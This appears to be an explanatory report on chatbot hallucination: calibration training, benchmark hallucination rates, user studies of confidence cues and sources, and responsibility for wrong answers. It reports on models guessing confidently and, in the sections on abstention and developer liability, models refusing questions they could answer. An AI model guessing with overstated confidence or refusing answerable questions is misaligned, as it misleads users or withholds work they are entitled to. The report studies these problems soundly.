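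Damani and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, on 20,000 questions from HotpotQA, a set of questions that each require facts from two passages. They removed one of the two passages from a third of the questions and both from another third, so the model often lacked the evidence it needed. They then tested it on more HotpotQA questions and on six unfamiliar sets covering trivia, mathematics, science and common sense. In the table, lower calibration error and higher AUC are better.

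| Method | HotpotQA: accuracy | Calibration error | AUC | Unfamiliar sets: accuracy | Calibration error | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training, stated confidence | 39.7% | 0.53 | 0.54 | 53.3% | 0.40 | 0.54 |
| Usual reward, stated confidence | 63.0% | 0.37 | 0.50 | 53.9% | 0.46 | 0.50 |
| Usual reward, token probabilities | 63.0% | 0.36 | 0.72 | 53.9% | 0.42 | 0.60 |
| Usual reward, second model predicting errors | 63.0% | 0.07 | 0.66 | 53.9% | 0.24 | 0.58 |
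| RLCR, stated confidence | 62.1% | 0.03 | 0.69 | 56.2% | 0.21 | 0.68 |

On HotpotQA, the new reward made stated confidence almost perfectly calibrated and lowered accuracy by less than one point. Stated confidence was less good at separating individual right answers from wrong ones. Its AUC was 0.69, far better than the 0.50 from the usual reward, but a wrong answer would still get more confidence than a right one in about three comparisons out of ten. Token probabilities had a slightly higher AUC despite their very poor calibration.

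On unfamiliar questions, training with the usual reward made calibration worse, which supports part of Kalai and colleagues' argument. RLCR improved calibration, but the remaining error of 0.21 is large enough that a user might read "90% sure" when the true figure is nearer 70%. The stated confidence was better at ranking answers, with an AUC of 0.68, so on these questions it would be more useful for choosing which answers to check than as a literal probability.

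Training on mathematics problems gave similar results, with calibration error of 0.10 compared with 0.26 under the usual reward. When the researchers first showed the model 500 examples of how to analyse its uncertainty, its calibration was the best of all, but its accuracy on unfamiliar subjects dropped significantly.

The experiments used a small model and questions with short answers that a program could mark. A single confidence score can't show which claim in a long chatbot reply is doubtful, and the method can't train on questions that have no agreed answer. RLCR also produces only a score, so someone still has to decide how low it must be before the product withholds an answer. Whether readers use the score well is a separate question.

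Later work has built on the method. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* presents it as a drop-in replacement for the usual reward. *RL-ARC* (2026) keeps the squared-error penalty but uses the confidence a model states during its reasoning as well as the confidence it gives with its final answer. It aims to improve calibration without losing much accuracy.

### How often current models guess

Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models, measures guessing with a benchmark of factual questions about subjects such as law, health, business and software. When it introduced the benchmark, Artificial Analysis (2025) argued, much as Kalai and colleagues do, that grading without a penalty for errors encourages models to attempt every question and companies to train them that way.

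Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, the current version, reports a "hallucination rate", which is the share of wrong answers among all the questions a model did not answer correctly, including those it declined to answer or answered only in part. The latest figures for GPT-6.2 Astra come from Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026), published in November, and those for the other three models come from its *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026), published in October.

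| Model | Developer | Effort setting | Hallucination rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | Maximum | 59% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | Maximum | 50% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | Google | High | 11% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | Google | High | 4% |

The effort setting, which controls how much a model reasons, can make a large difference. Gemini 4 Carbon's rate was 11% at high effort but 4% at medium.

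A rate of 59% does not mean that 59% of GPT-6.2 Astra's answers are wrong. The calculation leaves out every question the model got right, so a model can be very accurate and still have a high rate. Imagine two models that each face 100 questions:

- The bold model gets 70 right and 18 wrong, and abstains on 12. It failed to answer 30 correctly and guessed on 18 of them, a rate of 60%.
- The cautious model gets 50 right and 5 wrong, and abstains on 45. It failed to answer 50 correctly and guessed on 5 of them, a rate of 10%.

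Which model is better depends on how much a mistake costs:

| Penalty for each wrong answer | Bold model's score | Cautious model's score |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 70 | 50 |
| 1 | 52 | 45 |
| 3 | 16 | 35 |
| 9 | −92 | 5 |

The bold model is more useful overall unless a wrong answer does at least about one and a half times as much harm as a right answer does good. Someone settling a bet might prefer the bold model, but someone checking a drug dose would want the cautious one.

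Real models show the same split. Claude Fable 5.2 at maximum effort is the most accurate model on the test, with 79% of questions right. Its net score, the percentage right minus the percentage wrong, is 67, which implies about 12 wrong answers per 100 questions and a hallucination rate of about 57%. Gemini 4 Carbon at high effort got 58% right, and its hallucination rate of 11% implies about 5 wrong answers per 100 questions. When the models gave an answer, Fable was wrong about one time in eight and Carbon about one time in fourteen. Fable still has the higher net score because it got many more questions right.

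The rate can also improve when a model gets worse. If the bold model abstained on 20 of the questions it gets right, it would make just as many mistakes, but its rate would fall from 60% to 36%. A model that abstained on everything would score 0%. LFM3-1.7B, a tiny model, has the third-lowest rate on the current test, at 8%. The rate is therefore useful only alongside accuracy.

Models have improved since the test began. *AA-Omniscience* (2025) reported that, at launch, GPT-5 at high effort and Grok 4 tied for the highest accuracy at only 39%, with hallucination rates of 81% and 64% respectively. Only three leading models gave more right answers than wrong ones.

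Progress hasn't been steady, though. Artificial Analysis (2026) reported in September that OpenAI had cut the rate from 92% in GPT-5.6 Sol to 51% in GPT-6 Astra, both at maximum effort, without losing accuracy. On the updated test, the rate was 50% for GPT-6 Astra and 59% for its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra. Google's rate also rose from Argon to Carbon, though accuracy rose by 10 points.

Artificial Analysis includes this test among the nine that make up its general ranking of models, the Intelligence Index. That partly does what Kalai and colleagues asked for, since a model can now rise in a prominent ranking by guessing less. The test's net score deducts 1 point for each error, so a guess is worthwhile whenever the chance of being right exceeds 50%. A model that guesses often can still rank high overall, as GPT-6.2 Astra did when it placed second in November.

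### What abstaining costs

A model that abstains gives up some answers that would have been right. Suppose it answers only when it is at least 75% confident, and it is asked 100 questions, each with a 60% chance of being answered correctly. By abstaining on all of them, it avoids about 40 wrong answers but also withholds about 60 right ones. No threshold can avoid the wrong answers and keep the right ones unless the model can also tell which are wrong.

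Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026), which used the earlier version of the test, gives an idea of the size of this loss. Argon was far stronger overall than Google's older Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview but answered fewer factual questions correctly, 50% compared with 55%. A likely reason is that it abstained more often. GPT-6 Astra got 63% right, but its rate of 51% implies about 19 wrong answers per 100 questions, compared with Argon's 7 or 8. Argon therefore gave about 13 fewer right answers than Astra and 11 fewer wrong ones, and their net scores were almost equal, at 42 and 43. Some of the gap in accuracy may reflect what each model knows rather than how readily it guesses.

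Guessing less doesn't always lower a model's accuracy. GPT-6 Astra guessed much less than GPT-5.6 Sol and was no less accurate, which is possible if a model abstains mainly on questions it would have gotten wrong.

Refusals can also be unhelpful when a wrong answer would do little harm. Artificial Analysis makes an exception for work such as coding new features, where an attempt that might fail is still useful. A programmer can run the code to see whether it works, but a person who asks when a treaty came into force has no such test, so using one threshold for every use would suit neither very well.

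Kalai and colleagues mention that a model can also hedge, leave out doubtful details or ask the user a question instead of guessing or refusing. A model that can't give the exact date of a birthday might still be able to place it in autumn. That answer is more useful than "I don't know" and safer than naming a day, but benchmarks that expect one exact answer give no credit for it.

Web search can supply facts that a model lacks, and Kalai and colleagues cite several studies in which it reduced hallucinations. But when a search finds nothing conclusive, right-or-wrong grading still rewards guessing. Search may also not help with miscalculations, such as the miscounted letters.

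The hardest errors to deal with are those a model makes with high confidence. If its training text repeats a popular misconception, the model may give it consistently and with high probability, and no confidence threshold will filter it out. Frequent abstention could even make these errors more persuasive. A user who often sees a chatbot respond "I don't know" may reasonably conclude that its other answers are correct, which would be wrong for 5 of the cautious model's 55 answers.

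## Which cues and work routines help people tell right answers from wrong ones?

Even if a model states its confidence accurately, readers may ignore it or respond by doubting every answer equally. To judge whether a measure helps, researchers need to know how it changes both the share of wrong answers people accept and the share of right answers they accept.

The worker in the earlier example asked a chatbot 100 questions, and it answered 80 correctly. She accepted 90% of the right answers and 70% of the wrong ones. If a warning lowered both rates by 20 percentage points, she would catch four more errors but reject 16 more good answers. If a link to a source lowered only the rate for wrong answers by the same amount, she would catch the same four errors without rejecting any more good answers. Her overreliance would fall from 70% to 50% in both cases, but only the link would make her better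 at telling right answers from wrong ones.

### Expressions of doubt

In *I'm Not Sure, But*, Kim, Liao and colleagues (2024) tested whether a model's expressions of doubt reduce overreliance. In September 2023, 404 people in the United States answered eight yes-or-no medical questions, using any resources they liked. One group had no AI. The other three saw answers from a fictional AI search engine, which was right on four of the eight questions. The first of these three groups saw plain answers. For the second, half the answers opened with a first-person hedge, such as "I'm not sure, but it seems", and for the third, half opened with an impersonal hedge, such as "There is uncertainty, but it seems".

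First-person hedges lowered agreement with the AI from 80.9% to 74.8% and raised people's accuracy from 63.9% to 72.8%. Impersonal hedges had smaller effects that were not statistically significant. The researchers then analysed right and wrong answers separately, which they had not planned in advance:

| What people saw | Accepted wrong answers | Accepted right answers |
|---|---|---|
| No AI (gave the same answer anyway) | 35.3% | 77.9% |
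| Plain answers only | 67.0% | 88.5% |
| First-person group, answers without a hedge | 56.4% | 92.2% |
| First-person group, hedged answers | 48.0% | 89.2% |
| Impersonal group, answers without a hedge | 67.2% | 94.8% |
| Impersonal group, hedged answers | 52.0% | 83.1% |

A first-person hedge, such as "I'm not sure", lowered acceptance of wrong answers by about 8 points and of right answers by 3. An impersonal hedge lowered acceptance of wrong answers by 15 points and of right answers by 12, so much of its effect was to make people warier of answers in general. People who saw first-person hedges on some answers also accepted fewer of the unhedged wrong answers than people who saw no hedges. The hedges may have made them doubt the whole system, and they were less willing to use it in future.

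The hedges helped even though the researchers had placed them at random, regardless of whether an answer was right. They probably helped by leading people to search the internet, which can expose a wrong answer and confirm a right one. People in the first-person group reported searching for 34% of hedged answers and 23% of the others. Hedges should help more when they match the model's actual confidence, since Steyvers and colleagues found that people judged answers more accurately when the wording did so.

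Not everyone took a hedge as a reason to check the answer. Most people who saw hedges thought the AI had failed to find or understand a good answer, but one thought the hedge was there "to absolve it of responsibility in the event it is wrong". Someone who reads a hedge as legal caution has little reason to doubt the particular answer.

People without AI were the most accurate, at 74.2%, and the fastest. That result depends on the AI being wrong half the time. At the rates in the table, people with plain AI answers would be more accurate than people without AI once the AI was right on about 75% of the questions, assuming they behaved the same way with a better system.

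### Confidence labels

A confidence label can flag particular answers as doubtful, but it has to flag the ones that are likely to be wrong. In *Too Sure for Our Own Good*, Fregosi, Vicente and colleagues (2026) gave 184 people 20 logic puzzles with five options each. People answered each puzzle, saw a simulated AI's advice labelled with high, medium or low confidence, and could then change their answer. The AI was right on half the puzzles.

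On eight puzzles, the label showed high confidence when the advice was right and low confidence when it was wrong. On seven it was reversed, and on the other five it was "medium". The researchers call the first group well calibrated and the second miscalibrated, but they varied whether the label separated right advice from wrong, which is closer to discrimination than to calibration.

People's accuracy rose by 20 percentage points after they saw advice with fitting labels. With reversed labels it rose by 2 points, which may have been chance. The researchers also calculated two indexes of bad decisions, each of which would equal 1 if bad and good decisions were equally common:

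| Bad decision | AI's confidence high | AI's confidence low |
|---|---|---|
| Giving up a right answer for the AI's wrong one | 0.46 | 0.14 |
| Keeping a wrong answer when the AI was right | 0.53 | 5.96 |

High-confidence labels made people more likely to follow advice, whether it was right or wrong, and low-confidence labels made them more likely to ignore it. A label therefore helps only to the extent that it matches whether the advice is right. Real labels, such as the confidence stated by Damani and colleagues' model, would fall between the two kinds of label in this experiment.

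The size of the benefit is uncertain. Everyone saw the same puzzles with the same labels in the same order, so some of the 20-point gain may reflect which puzzles got fitting labels. Also, no group saw the advice without a label.

A much larger experiment found that cues had small effects on what people believed. In *When Should I Trust This?*, Warren, Eser and colleagues (2026) showed 5,151 American users of generative AI a screenshot of a chatbot's answer about plant care, physics or a drug dose. Four of the six researchers did the work at Meta, which makes a chatbot. Some answers were badly wrong. One advised watering a snake plant every day, and another gave a starting dose of the blood-pressure drug labetalol five times too high. Most people also saw a confidence label, a percentage, source icons or a sentence about whether sources agreed.

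When a screenshot included a confidence indicator, people rated the accuracy of right answers 3.77 out of 5 on average and wrong ones 3.62. The averages were the same for answers marked as high confidence (3.77) and low confidence (3.62), so the confidence level shown changed people's beliefs about as much as whether the answer was right. Its effect did not detectably differ between right and wrong answers. Ratings differed little between types of indicator, and people often rated an answer with an indicator no differently from one without.

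The participants only rated a screenshot. They did not have to use the answer, so the experiment can't show whether they would have accepted it.

Warren and colleagues also interviewed eight people, who disagreed about what a confidence score means. Some took a percentage as the chance that the answer was right, while others took it as the share of the answer that was accurate or came from the cited source. One took high confidence to mean "you double-checked, you verified" and so saw no need to check. If "85% confident" is accurate, this participant would leave unchecked the 15 in every 100 such answers that are wrong.

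When the researchers revealed which answers were right, people lost the most trust in a chatbot that had been confidently wrong. Warren and colleagues therefore suggest that developers may do better to err on the side of low confidence. That might protect a chatbot's reputation, but people in the puzzle experiment often ignored correct advice marked as low confidence, so understating confidence would reduce overreliance partly by increasing underreliance.

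### Explanations, sources and contradictions

Chatbots usually explain their answers, and many now link to sources. In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025) tested these two features separately. They gave 308 people eight factual questions each, along with prepared answers from a fictional model that was right half the time. Each answer came with an explanation, three links, both or neither.

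| Shown with the answer | Accepted wrong answers | Accepted right answers |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 78.2% | 67.2% |
| Explanation | 82.8% | 78.2% |
| Sources | 68.2% | 73.4% |
| Explanation and sources | 76.9% | 79.9% |

The researchers chose questions that most people get wrong, such as whether lungs or skin contain a higher percentage of water, so people who saw only an answer accepted more wrong answers than right ones. Explanations made people more likely to accept both right and wrong answers. Sources helped people tell the two apart, lowering acceptance of wrong answers by 10 points and raising acceptance of right ones by 6.

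Adding sources helped less when an answer already had an explanation, which is the form most chatbots would use. In that case, sources lowered acceptance of wrong answers by about 6 points and raised acceptance of right ones by less than 2.

Removing explanations and showing only links could leave people with fewer right answers. If the AI were right 90% of the time and people accepted answers at the rates in the table, they would end up with right answers 74% of the time when they saw both, 72% with explanations alone and 69% with sources alone. Sources alone would give the best results only if the AI were right less than about 57% of the time. This calculation treats all mistakes as equally serious, so it may not hold where accepting a wrong answer does much more harm than rejecting a right one.

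The source links were real, relevant and mostly accurate, but 189 of the 308 participants never opened one. When people did open a link, they still accepted 63% of wrong answers, compared with 76% when links were available but they opened none. They also spent longer on the question when they opened a link, 2.1 minutes instead of 1.1. People who chose to click may have been more careful to begin with, so the links may not have caused all of the difference.

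Contradictions within an answer can also help people notice that it is wrong. One explanation put more than two-thirds of South Americans in Brazil, but listed Brazil's population as 213 million and the continent's as 430 million. People accepted 69.7% of wrong answers with contradictory explanations and 83.3% of those with consistent ones. Only three of the 12 wrong explanations contained a contradiction, and the researchers had not added the contradictions deliberately, so the difference could come from those three questions. No right answer contained a contradiction, so the experiment can't show whether contradictions would also make people reject right answers.

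Kim and colleagues (2025) suggest that software could find and highlight contradictions. This would catch only some errors, since a consistent answer can still be false.

The effort a check takes seems to matter a great deal. *AI Watchdog* (2026) summarises five studies with 731 people in which explanations reduced overreliance only when checking the AI took less effort than doing the task alone. Checking that 213 is about half of 430 takes a few seconds, while opening three web pages takes longer and may not settle the question.

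Making evidence easier to reach doesn't always lead people to rely less on a model's text. The *PaperTrail* interface, which shows each claim beside its evidence, lowered trust in the model among 26 people but did not detectably change how much they relied on its text. Several participants edited little because they were short of time.

### Citations that do not support the claim

Irrelevant citations can still make an answer look researched. In *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Responses* (2025), people asked a system their own questions and received answers with zero, one or five citations. Some citations were relevant, and the researchers took others at random from earlier questions. People reported more trust in answers with citations, even random ones, and less trust when they checked the citations. The researchers measured trust, not whether people used the answers.

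Sohn, Hong and Park (2025), in *Verbalized Uncertainty and Citation Match in LLM Question Answering*, tested hedges and mismatched citations together. Participants saw trivia answers, half of which included "I'm not sure". Each answer cited a source that either supported it or was unrelated to it. Participants opened the source for 70% of hedged answers and 30% of the others. After opening it, they adopted 58% of answers with a supporting source and 16% of those with an unrelated one.

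The study was a pilot with six participants, which is too few for this result to be encouraging. Across all trials, hedging lowered adoption from 60% to 50% when the source was unrelated and from 63% to 57% when it matched, but a sample this small can't show whether those reductions really differ. The published figures also imply that when people did not open the source, they adopted around 90% or more of the answers with unrelated citations but only about 60% of those with matching ones. They could hardly have known which citations matched without opening the source, so this difference suggests that the results are unreliable.

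The study also didn't report results separately for right and wrong answers, although half were wrong. A model can give a right answer with a useless citation, so a reader who correctly spots the bad citation can still be wrong to reject the answer. Readers can open a source to see whether it supports the claim, but if it doesn't, they still have to look elsewhere to find out whether the claim is true.

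### Disclaimers, highlighting and hidden answers

Bo, Wan and Anderson (2024), in *To Rely or Not to Rely?*, compared a simple disclaimer with two measures that ask more of the reader. They gave 400 people two hard logic questions from the LSAT and photographs of two jars, one of chickpeas and one of jellybeans, whose contents they had to estimate. People answered, read advice generated with GPT-4o and answered again. The researchers chose at random whether the advice for each question was good or bad, and gave it in one of four forms:

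- Plain advice with a short explanation.
- The same advice followed by a disclaimer that began, "Remember to verify this information and adapt it to your specific problem".
- The same advice with red or pink highlighting on words to which the model had given a low probability.
- Advice with the answer left out. The logic advice argued for an option without naming it, and the estimation advice stopped before the final calculation.

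The results below cover only cases where a person's first answer differed from the advice. For the jars, moving an estimate towards the advice by any amount counts as following it.

| Form of advice | Logic: followed bad advice | Logic: followed good advice | Jars: followed bad advice | Jars: followed good advice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 56% | 66% | 85% | 91% |
| Disclaimer | 44% | 71% | 78% | 91% |
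| Highlighting | 38% | 52% | 77% | 93% |
| Answer left out | 37% | 58% | 57% | 67% |

On the logic questions, highlighting produced one of the largest drops in overreliance, but it lowered the use of good advice by almost as much, although this second drop was not statistically significant. The disclaimer looks better, because people who saw it followed less bad advice and slightly more good advice.

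The researchers' overall score was the rate of following good advice divided by the rate of following bad advice. Only the disclaimer significantly improved this score, and only on the logic questions. The result was modest (p = 0.04), and the researchers did not correct for multiple comparisons.

A ratio like this can improve just because people follow less advice overall. If someone went from following 60% of good advice and 40% of bad advice to following 20% and 10%, the ratio would rise from 1.5 to 2, but the gap between the two rates would halve. This does not explain the disclaimer's result, since people used no less of the good advice.

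Leaving out the answer worked poorly for the jars. It greatly reduced the use of both good and bad advice, and nearly doubled the time people spent on the advice relative to their first answer. When the researchers counted only estimates that moved more than halfway towards the advice, people followed 45% of both the good and the bad advice. Many may have decided that finishing the calculation wasn't worth the trouble.

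Highlighting may have failed partly because a low probability can mean the model could have phrased something differently, not that the claim is doubtful. Participants knew the colours marked uncertainty, but not how the researchers had measured it. A better measure of uncertainty might help, but Warren and colleagues cite another study with the same problem, in which highlighting uncertain passages reduced overreliance but also made people reject more right answers.

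The disclaimer's success is surprising because chatbots already often tell people to check their answers. Its wording is closer to the instructions that Kelley and colleagues' respondents liked than to a simple statement that AI makes mistakes. The researchers who tested the disclaimer had asked participants not to look anything up, so it probably worked by making them think again. But each person saw it at most four times, and Bo and colleagues doubt that the effect would last, because people learn to ignore a warning that appears with every answer.

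Another experiment suggests that warnings can lower trust in AI without helping people decide when to rely on it. In *Beyond "AI Can Make Mistakes"* (2026), information about the risks of using language models for health questions lowered general trust in them by 0.45 standard deviations, but overall, people did not become more confident about when to rely on them. Those who knew more about AI did become more confident, while those who knew less mainly lost trust. Greater confidence also doesn't prove that people correctly judge when to rely on AI.

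### Committing to an answer before seeing the advice

Everyone in Bo and colleagues' experiment had to answer before seeing the advice. This is a form of cognitive forcing, which interrupts automatic acceptance by making people think before they can use an AI's recommendation. Other forms delay the recommendation or show it only on request.

*AI Watchdog* reports that in one-off decisions, cognitive forcing has reduced overreliance more reliably than explanations have. But three versions of it failed to reduce the influence of AI recommendations when 373 people assessed psychiatric patients' risk of violence. They were least effective for people who do not enjoy effortful thinking, who may be the most likely to accept an answer without examining it.

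People can still rely too much on AI advice after answering a question themselves. In Bo and colleagues' experiment, the group given plain advice answered the logic questions before seeing it, but still followed 56% of the bad advice that contradicted their answers. Because every group answered first, the experiment can't show how much worse people would have done if they hadn't.

The routine would also give an employer a record of what the worker thought before seeing the AI's answer. With that record and the correct answers, the employer could calculate how often the AI corrected the worker and how often it misled them. Because the worker has to do the task unaided first, the routine suits decisions a person would have made anyway, such as a diagnosis, better than questions they couldn't attempt alone.

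Doing extra work before getting an answer can even make people less careful. AI assistants increasingly ask clarifying questions, such as whether a customer would rather install a lock or have someone else do it. In *Is That Clear?*, Zheng, Zheng and colleagues (2026) had 180 people use an assistant for everyday decisions like this one. Half of them first answered two clarifying questions. Each person received one sound recommendation and two that broke a stated requirement, such as a deadline or a budget.

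People who had answered questions accepted 76% of the sound recommendations unchanged, compared with 61% among those who hadn't. They also accepted 52% of the faulty ones, compared with 39%. They felt less need to double-check and spent an average of 55 seconds reviewing a recommendation, compared with 81 seconds for the other group. Trust in the assistant did not differ measurably between the groups, so a trust questionnaire would not have revealed the change.

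People accepted 60% of recommendations with an error in a part of the plan that the assistant had asked about, and 43% of those with an error elsewhere. Cognitive forcing makes people work out an answer, but the assistant asked only what they wanted. Seeing their preferences in the recommendation may have made them feel that the assistant had dealt with that part of the decision.

Vague suspicion also helped little in this experiment. Participants accepted 24% of the faulty paragraphs when they later said they had noticed the planted error, 90% when they said they had only suspected something was wrong, and 92% when they said they had noticed nothing. These figures rely on participants' recollections, but they suggest that making people uneasy isn't enough and that a cue has to help them find the error.

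### Training, required checks and audits

Employers usually can't redesign a chatbot, but they can train staff and set rules for checking its answers. There is much less evidence for these routines than for cues on the screen.

Studies of training often measure what people know. *Train Yourself as an LLM* (2026) tested a course in which people played the part of a language model being trained. Participants scored 55.2 on an AI-literacy scale, compared with 51.4 for a control group, and one of the largest gains was in understanding data. These scores don't measure whether participants would accept fewer wrong answers or more right ones.

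Xiao, Wang and colleagues (2026) note in *Misalignment Between Educators' Testing and End Users' Behavior* that evidence for training educators comes largely from self-reports, knowledge tests and interviews. They instead analysed more than 17,000 messages from chatbots that educators had built on a course for 87 people. These messages are closer to real practice, but they can't show how often the educators would have accepted wrong answers without the course.

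The evidence on doctors is also indirect. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* mentions recent work suggesting that AI support may help physicians more when they also receive training. But better average diagnoses could come from using more good advice, rejecting more bad advice or both. The trial in Pakistan can't show whether training helps, because all its physicians had taken the 20-hour course. Gillespie and colleagues' survey can't show this either, because trained employees may have differed from the others in many ways.

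Requiring staff to check AI output will help only if the checks can find the errors. In *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), 36 people did programming tasks with an AI agent that sometimes produced code with defects that caused no visible failure. Participants were often highly confident in faulty work. Some ran generic checks that could not have exposed the defect, and others misread evidence of it.

This suggests that employers should tell staff what to check instead of asking them to confirm that they checked. For a program that calculates refunds, "try an order with two discounts and compare the result with a calculation by hand" is a better instruction than "run the tests". For a legal brief, the rule could be to open every cited case and find the passage. These suggestions are inferences from how people failed in the experiment, not results from a trial of required checks.

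Researchers can test how well people check AI answers by planting errors in them. In *EduPanel* (2026), experts reviewed an AI's ratings of teaching videos after the researchers had deliberately made some of the ratings wrong. The experts caught 44% of the planted errors (55% of the largest but only 29% of the smallest) and wrongly objected to 10% of the sound ratings. Even when they recognised a problem, they often left their own rating unchanged.

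An employer could run similar drills, but this study measured detection once and did not test whether practice improved it. The type of error also matters. In a pilot for the experiment on clarifying questions, six of 21 people spotted a recommendation that broke a stated requirement, while only one spotted a factual error that contradicted the source. Obvious mistakes in a drill could make staff overconfident in their checking, and too many mistakes could make them reject good answers, which is why a drill should also count false alarms.

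In a sampled audit, someone carefully checks a random selection of answers that staff have already accepted. The case for it here is based on a calculation. The worker with 100 questions accepted 86 answers, 14 of them wrong. Checking 20 of those 86 at random would almost certainly find at least one error. But if only 1% of accepted answers were wrong, an auditor would need to check about 300 to have a 95% chance of finding an error. As models improve, small audits will more often find no errors, even if a few serious ones remain.

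An audit also depends on how well the auditor can spot errors. Someone who reviewed all 86 answers and performed like the experts in *EduPanel* would flag about six of the 14 wrong answers and about seven of the 72 right ones. The total of 13 would be close to the actual number of errors, but more than half of the flagged answers would be right and about eight errors would remain.

An employer would learn from a reliable audit how often accepted answers are wrong, and might find recurring errors, such as invented citations or outdated prices. Staff could then check answers prone to those errors more closely.

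### How the measures compare

The table shows acceptance rates first without each measure and then with it, unless noted otherwise. Rates from different experiments are not directly comparable, because the tasks differed and because Bo and colleagues counted only cases where a person had first given a different answer.

| Measure | Accepting wrong answers | Accepting right answers | Cost in time | Strength of evidence |
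|---|---|---|---|---|
| First-person hedge | 56% to 48% | 92% to 89% | No clear increase | Moderate: Kim and colleagues (2024), 404 people, but an unplanned analysis and random hedges |
| Impersonal hedge | 67% to 52% | 95% to 83% | About 23 seconds per question | Moderate to weak: same experiment, no significant overall gain in accuracy |
| Confidence label | Higher with high confidence, lower with low | Higher with high confidence, lower with low | Not measured | Moderate that labels influence people, weak on the size of the benefit: Fregosi and colleagues, 184 people |
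| Explanation | 78% to 83% | 67% to 78% | No clear increase | Moderate: Kim and colleagues (2025), 308 people |
| Sources added to a bare answer | 78% to 68% | 67% to 73% | 11 to 30 seconds per question | Moderate: same experiment, with good sources only |
| Sources added to an explanation | 83% to 77% | 78% to 80% | 13 to 23 seconds per question | Moderate: same experiment, with good sources only |
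| Visible contradiction in an explanation | 83% to 70% | Unknown | No clear increase | Weak: three questions, not varied by design |
| Disclaimer | 56% to 44% on logic | 66% to 71% on logic | Little | Moderate to weak: Bo and colleagues, 400 people, clear benefit on one of two tasks |
| Highlighted uncertainty | 56% to 38% on logic | 66% to 52% on logic | Some | Moderate that it makes people warier: same experiment |
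| Answer left out | 56% to 37% on logic, 85% to 57% on jars | 66% to 58% on logic, 91% to 67% on jars | Up to about twice as long on the advice | Moderate that it makes people warier: same experiment |
| Clarifying questions | 39% to 52% | 61% to 76% | About 26 seconds less review | Moderate: Zheng and colleagues, 180 people |
| Answering before seeing the advice | Lower in some experiments, unchanged in another | Unclear | Time to do the task unaided | Mixed |
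| AI training | Unclear | Unclear | Up to 20 hours | Weak: mostly test scores and self-reports |
| Required checks, planted-error drills and sampled audits | Unclear | Unclear | Depends on how many answers staff check | Inference from related experiments |

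## Who is responsible when a worker acts on a wrong answer?

Suppose a company gives its customer-service staff a chatbot. The chatbot wrongly tells a worker that a customer can claim a refund, the worker tells the customer, and the customer spends money expecting to get it back. The developer trained the model, the employer chose to use it for this job, and the worker repeated the answer without checking. Each of them might have prevented the loss.

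Responsibility for a wrong answer involves three duties: to reduce errors, to disclose how often and where they occur, and to answer for the harm, either by paying for it or by accepting a penalty. Different parties can hold these duties. Developers are best able to reduce a model's errors. Developers and employers both have information about those errors that a worker lacks, so both have something to disclose. The duty to answer for harm is the most disputed. Courts have readily imposed it on lawyers and companies that used a chatbot's false answers, but they disagree about whether it applies to chatbot developers.

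### The case for holding developers responsible

A developer can remove an error at its source. If a fault appeared in a million answers and each took a minute to check, users would need almost 17,000 hours to catch it every time, while the developer might have to fix it only once. The developer also has its own test results, chooses how confident the product sounds and earns money from its use. Some technology workers in Google's focus groups felt this responsibility themselves.

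A regional court in Munich reasoned similarly when it held Google responsible for false summaries its AI wrote. The court pointed out that Google had introduced the AI and offered it to users, and that only Google could influence its algorithms (LG München I, 2026). *AI companies don't want to be legally responsible for their chatbots* (Bhardwaj, 2026) argues more broadly that American courts should hold chatbot makers accountable for the harm their chatbots cause.

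Developers can reply that they don't know what people will do with an answer. The same wrong date could lose someone a pub quiz or make a lawyer miss a filing deadline. Developers also can't promise a model that never makes mistakes. If they had to pay for every loss, they might make their models refuse many questions they could have answered correctly, or charge all users for risks that only a few of them take.

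This is a good argument against making developers pay for all the harm, but a much weaker one against disclosure, because a developer doesn't need to know about the filing deadline to report that its model often gets dates wrong. The report would have to be specific to be useful. The customer-service worker learns almost nothing from "AI can make mistakes", but if she read "wrong on 6 of 200 test questions about refunds", she would know to look up the refund policy. The developer could publish results for general subjects, but the employer would probably have to test the model on its own policies.

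### The case for holding employers responsible

The employer, as deployer, chooses the tool and the task and decides how much time staff have to check answers. A worker who receives 60 answers a day and takes three minutes to check each one needs three hours for checking. An employer that tells her to check everything but gives her only half an hour has in effect decided that most answers will go unchecked.

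*AI Adoption Across a Multinational Workforce* (Ali, Rodríguez Velázquez et al., 2026) describes a technology company that gave staff an AI tool and left them with the risk. The company, which had more than 300,000 employees, added AI-written answers to the system that staff used to look up human-resources policies. The answers drew on company documents and linked to them. An interviewee who helped run the tool said that staff were always told they could use AI, "but the risk is on you", and wondered how to get people to use it on those terms.

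Another interviewee thought that colleagues trusted the tool's answers because it belonged to the company. Of the 25 employees who completed a survey, 13 said they never or rarely clicked the sources. Some found the answers sufficient, but others checked them by asking colleagues or using the older search system. Ali and colleagues also found that staff sometimes blamed the AI for poor answers when the real cause was outdated or badly organised company documents.

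The employer controlled the documents and lent its authority to the tool, while warning staff that they used it at their own risk. The evidence comes from one company, with a small survey and ten interviews, and the researchers didn't measure how many wrong answers employees acted on. But a warning doesn't correct an outdated leave policy, and an employee may have no way to tell that the policy is outdated.

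An employer that buys a chatbot can try it on questions whose answers it knows, limit it to certain tasks or decide not to use it. It seems fair to hold the employer responsible for those decisions. But the employer can object that it didn't build the model and can't inspect or retrain it, and the developer may release a new version that behaves differently. A small business may also understand the chatbot no better than its staff do. It seems less fair, then, to make the employer bear the whole cost of a fault that reasonable testing would have missed. A contract with the developer could divide that cost.

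### The case for holding users responsible

Users usually know best what depends on an answer. A worker knows whether she is drafting a joke for a leaving card or telling a customer how to spend £2,000. She is also often the last person who can stop a wrong answer before it does harm.

Because the worker is the last person to handle the answer, she can also be a convenient person to blame. In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish compares people in this position to the part of a car that collapses in a crash to protect the driver. The nearest human absorbs the blame for an automated system over which they had little control, and this protects the system and the organisations behind it. One of her examples is the 2009 crash of Air France flight 447. The autopilot disconnected, the pilots suddenly had to take over an aircraft they usually left to automation,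 and much of the later discussion centred on their errors.

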